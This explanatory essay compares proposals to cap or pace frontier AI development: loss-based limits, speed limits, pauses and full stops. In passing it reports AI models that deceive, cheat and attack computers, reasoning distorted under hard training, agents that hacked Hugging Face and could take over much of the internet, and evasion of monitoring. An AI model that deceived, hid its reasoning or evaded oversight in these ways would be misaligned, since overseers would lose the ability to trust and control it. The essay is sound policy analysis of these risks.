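The measurement could also explain part of the bend. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this produced the curve's shape. Newer models train more on code, so they might predict it better without being more capable in general. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. A later study of open-weight models got much the same main result with code as with ordinary web text, which makes the code explanation less likely.

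Whatever caused the fall, there is no sign of a jump in loss at 0.76, where the mathematical results began. A smooth improvement could still have produced them quite suddenly. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps, and each fall of 0.03 in loss adds one unit of capability. A fall of only 0.06 would then raise capability from two to four units above the difficulty of each step. On the S-curve for a single step, that raises the chance of completing the whole proof from 8 to 70 percent.

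This example shows that an ability can appear suddenly without a step in the loss curve, but not that the models' mathematical ability did. OpenAI also changed its later training and how long its models work on a problem. To isolate the effect of loss, it would have to give models at many points between 0.91 and 0.76 the same later training and the same tests. The closest experiment is Du and colleagues' work on small models, where some scores stayed at chance until loss fell to a particular value, then rose gradually.

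Mowshowitz quotes an observation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This supports Pachocki's case for a general limit but also makes the right limit hard to choose. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation based on the assumption that another fall in loss of 0.06 to 0.08 will bring abilities as striking as those that came with earlier falls.

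Equal falls in loss may not be equally important. Even a perfect model couldn't predict some of the text, so loss has a floor. If the floor were 0.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed 16 percent of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31 percent. With a floor of 0.6, the figures would be 21 and 50 percent. Successive limits might therefore need to be closer together as loss falls, but nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code.

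### What loss leaves out

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these examples, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

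| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible change in loss. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

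Capability and loss also sped up at different times. The faster rise in ECI scores that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 began during the long period when OpenAI's loss stayed flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse for 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the ECI and another index, the MCI, did not. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how well models use many output tokens. Loss would not reflect those differences, because it measures how well a model predicts one token at a time.

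Kaplan also expects that developers who couldn't lower the loss any further under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Pachocki's September essay gives this some support. He warns that training a model hard on very difficult goals can teach it to distort apparently well-behaved reasoning to reach them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further concern that developers could spend the time under a cap finding better training methods.

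The two companies' arguments conflict here. More pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing anything down, while more reinforcement learning gives them a stronger incentive to pursue a goal by any available means. Nobody has shown which is worse for safety at a given level of capability, and Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, so a limit on loss alone could make models either easier or harder to control.

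### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that loss and its release date. The release date stands in for everything that improved apart from pretraining.

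At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52 percent as fast (35 to 75 percent). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. With such a cap, a 20-point gain would take almost three years instead of a year and a half.

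Even that much slowing is uncertain. Developers under a cap would have more reason to improve later training than the developers in Ivanov's data had, so they might gain more than 6.9 points a year. But makers of open models may have learned later-training methods from the leading companies, which would make progress at a fixed loss look faster than the leaders could achieve themselves. Ivanov doesn't know whether his result would carry over. He also notes that halving the pace could still be worthwhile, or even about the right amount of slowing.

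### Cheating and comparing companies

A developer could also meet a cap without limiting its model's capability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing it, so its average loss is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. A real company might train less on the kind of text used for the test, or alter the test's format. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its score on a known set of text (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

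Even honestly reported losses from different companies aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. A shared capability cap set at a loss of 0.80 per token would stop only the second model's developer.

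The adjustment is simple, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that the company could make it. In its tests, Magic divided total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which gives a figure that doesn't depend on tokens. The choice of text would still matter. In Magic's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are almost tied on private code, at 0.202 and 0.203 bits per byte, but Nemotron is clearly better on mathematical reasoning, at 0.619 to DeepSeek's 0.678. Ivanov found that losses on broad mixtures of text agreed more closely than losses on individual datasets, so a mixture would be fairer.

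OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so, according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves can be compared. A shared limit would probably require an outside tester with access to every company's base models and a varied collection of new text that no developer had seen.

Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to manipulate than loss alone, and would have caught the gains from GPT-4o to o3. But Kaplan has not proposed specific limits on any of these measures. Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements" besides loss, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give loss.

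### Limiting the pace

Other proposals limit how quickly models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hacked computers.

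Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

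His plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as banking regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements would raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators.

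By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a law should include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which AI improves itself without human control), and pacing the frontier of AI. The essay's waiting periods are 14 days and, for a future law, 60 to 90 days.

The simple model of self-accelerating research illustrates how much the length of a pause could matter. In the version that speeds up, r = 1.25 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Suppose the developer must pause after every doubling before using the result to build the next.

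| Pause after each doubling | First ten doublings | Most doublings in a year | Largest yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | no limit | no limit |
| 14 days | 3.3 years | 26 | about 70 million times |
| 60 days | 4.5 years | 6 | about 70 times |
| 90 days | 5.4 years | 4 | about 17 times |

In the model, any fixed pause prevents runaway growth, but with a 14-day pause, growth is still so fast that the difference hardly matters. With a pause of 60 to 90 days, software gains alone would stay well below a thousandfold per year, where Anthropic's danger range begins.

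A law would probably have to count models, since nobody can observe a doubling of software quality directly. A developer could then comply with fewer pauses by making each model a bigger advance on the last, so regulators would also need to limit the size of each advance.

They would also have to decide what the normal pace is. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous commentator argues that the pace of model improvement about doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, which would make AI's help with research a less important cause than METR estimated. If so, under a limit based on Anthropic's earlier pace, an ordinary change of method would count as the start of a feedback loop.

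Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making the pace of progress easier to observe by publishing how much AI research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Regulators could use these measures to see the causes of faster progress before it appears in finished models.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and they suggest Pachocki's loss measure as the yardstick. A company could move quickly between limits but would have to stop at each one until it showed that its safeguards were adequate. Under Amodei's speed limits, it could instead keep improving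 its models at a controlled rate.

### Slowing a climb and slowing a jump

If risk climbs gradually, a slower pace gives developers more time to add safeguards. In the earlier example, each new layer of safeguards became worthwhile after another 14 points of capability. Suppose a layer takes a year to build. If capability rises 20 points a year, the layer is ready more than three months late, and by then expected harm has doubled since the layer became worthwhile. At 10 points a year, it is ready almost five months early. Developers can also see small harms along the way and adjust.

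A slower pace helps less if risk jumps at a particular score. Scores would take about four months to rise from 43 to a jump at 50 if they grew by 20 points a year, and about eight months if they grew by 10. The extra four months are useful if somebody uses them to find the jump or prepare for it, but otherwise the same harm arrives later. A slower pace does make a jump easier to catch, because a developer that tests every three months would see scores rise by 2.5 points between tests instead of 5. But the tests would have to cover the ability that causes the harm, and it may be one that nobody has thought of.

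Some limits could make progress more sudden. In a reply to Davidmanheim, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman warns that developers under a cap on models would keep discovering better methods. If research continued at its old pace during a year-long cap, developers could release a year's worth of progress at once when the cap ended, or a country that stole the methods could use them without any cap. He would prefer limits on computing power, or a delay before companies deploy new models. Limits on computing power would also slow some of the research, because experiments require computing power.

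### Critics who want a full stop

Some critics think slowing down doesn't go far enough. Davidmanheim argues that when the risk is high and nobody knows which rules are right, companies should start by stopping all training until they agree on the rules. The mathematician Olle Häggström and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also want a complete halt.

Their case is strongest if risk jumps and the harm afterwards is enormous. In the earlier example of a jump near 50, raising the harm after it from 10 units to 10,000 would lower the threshold for precautions from about 43 to below 30. Present models might then already be past the point where it is reasonable to continue, and progress at any speed would make matters worse. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the probability of a jump far below the expected level, which nobody has measured.

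Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to delay AI's benefits, and believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

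A stop works only if the important developers take part. If all but one stopped, the remaining company would set the pace, and the others would have given up their influence over how it built its models. A shared stop would avoid this, but like each of OpenAI's proposed limits, it would need a condition for ending. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to gather strong evidence that resuming is safe.
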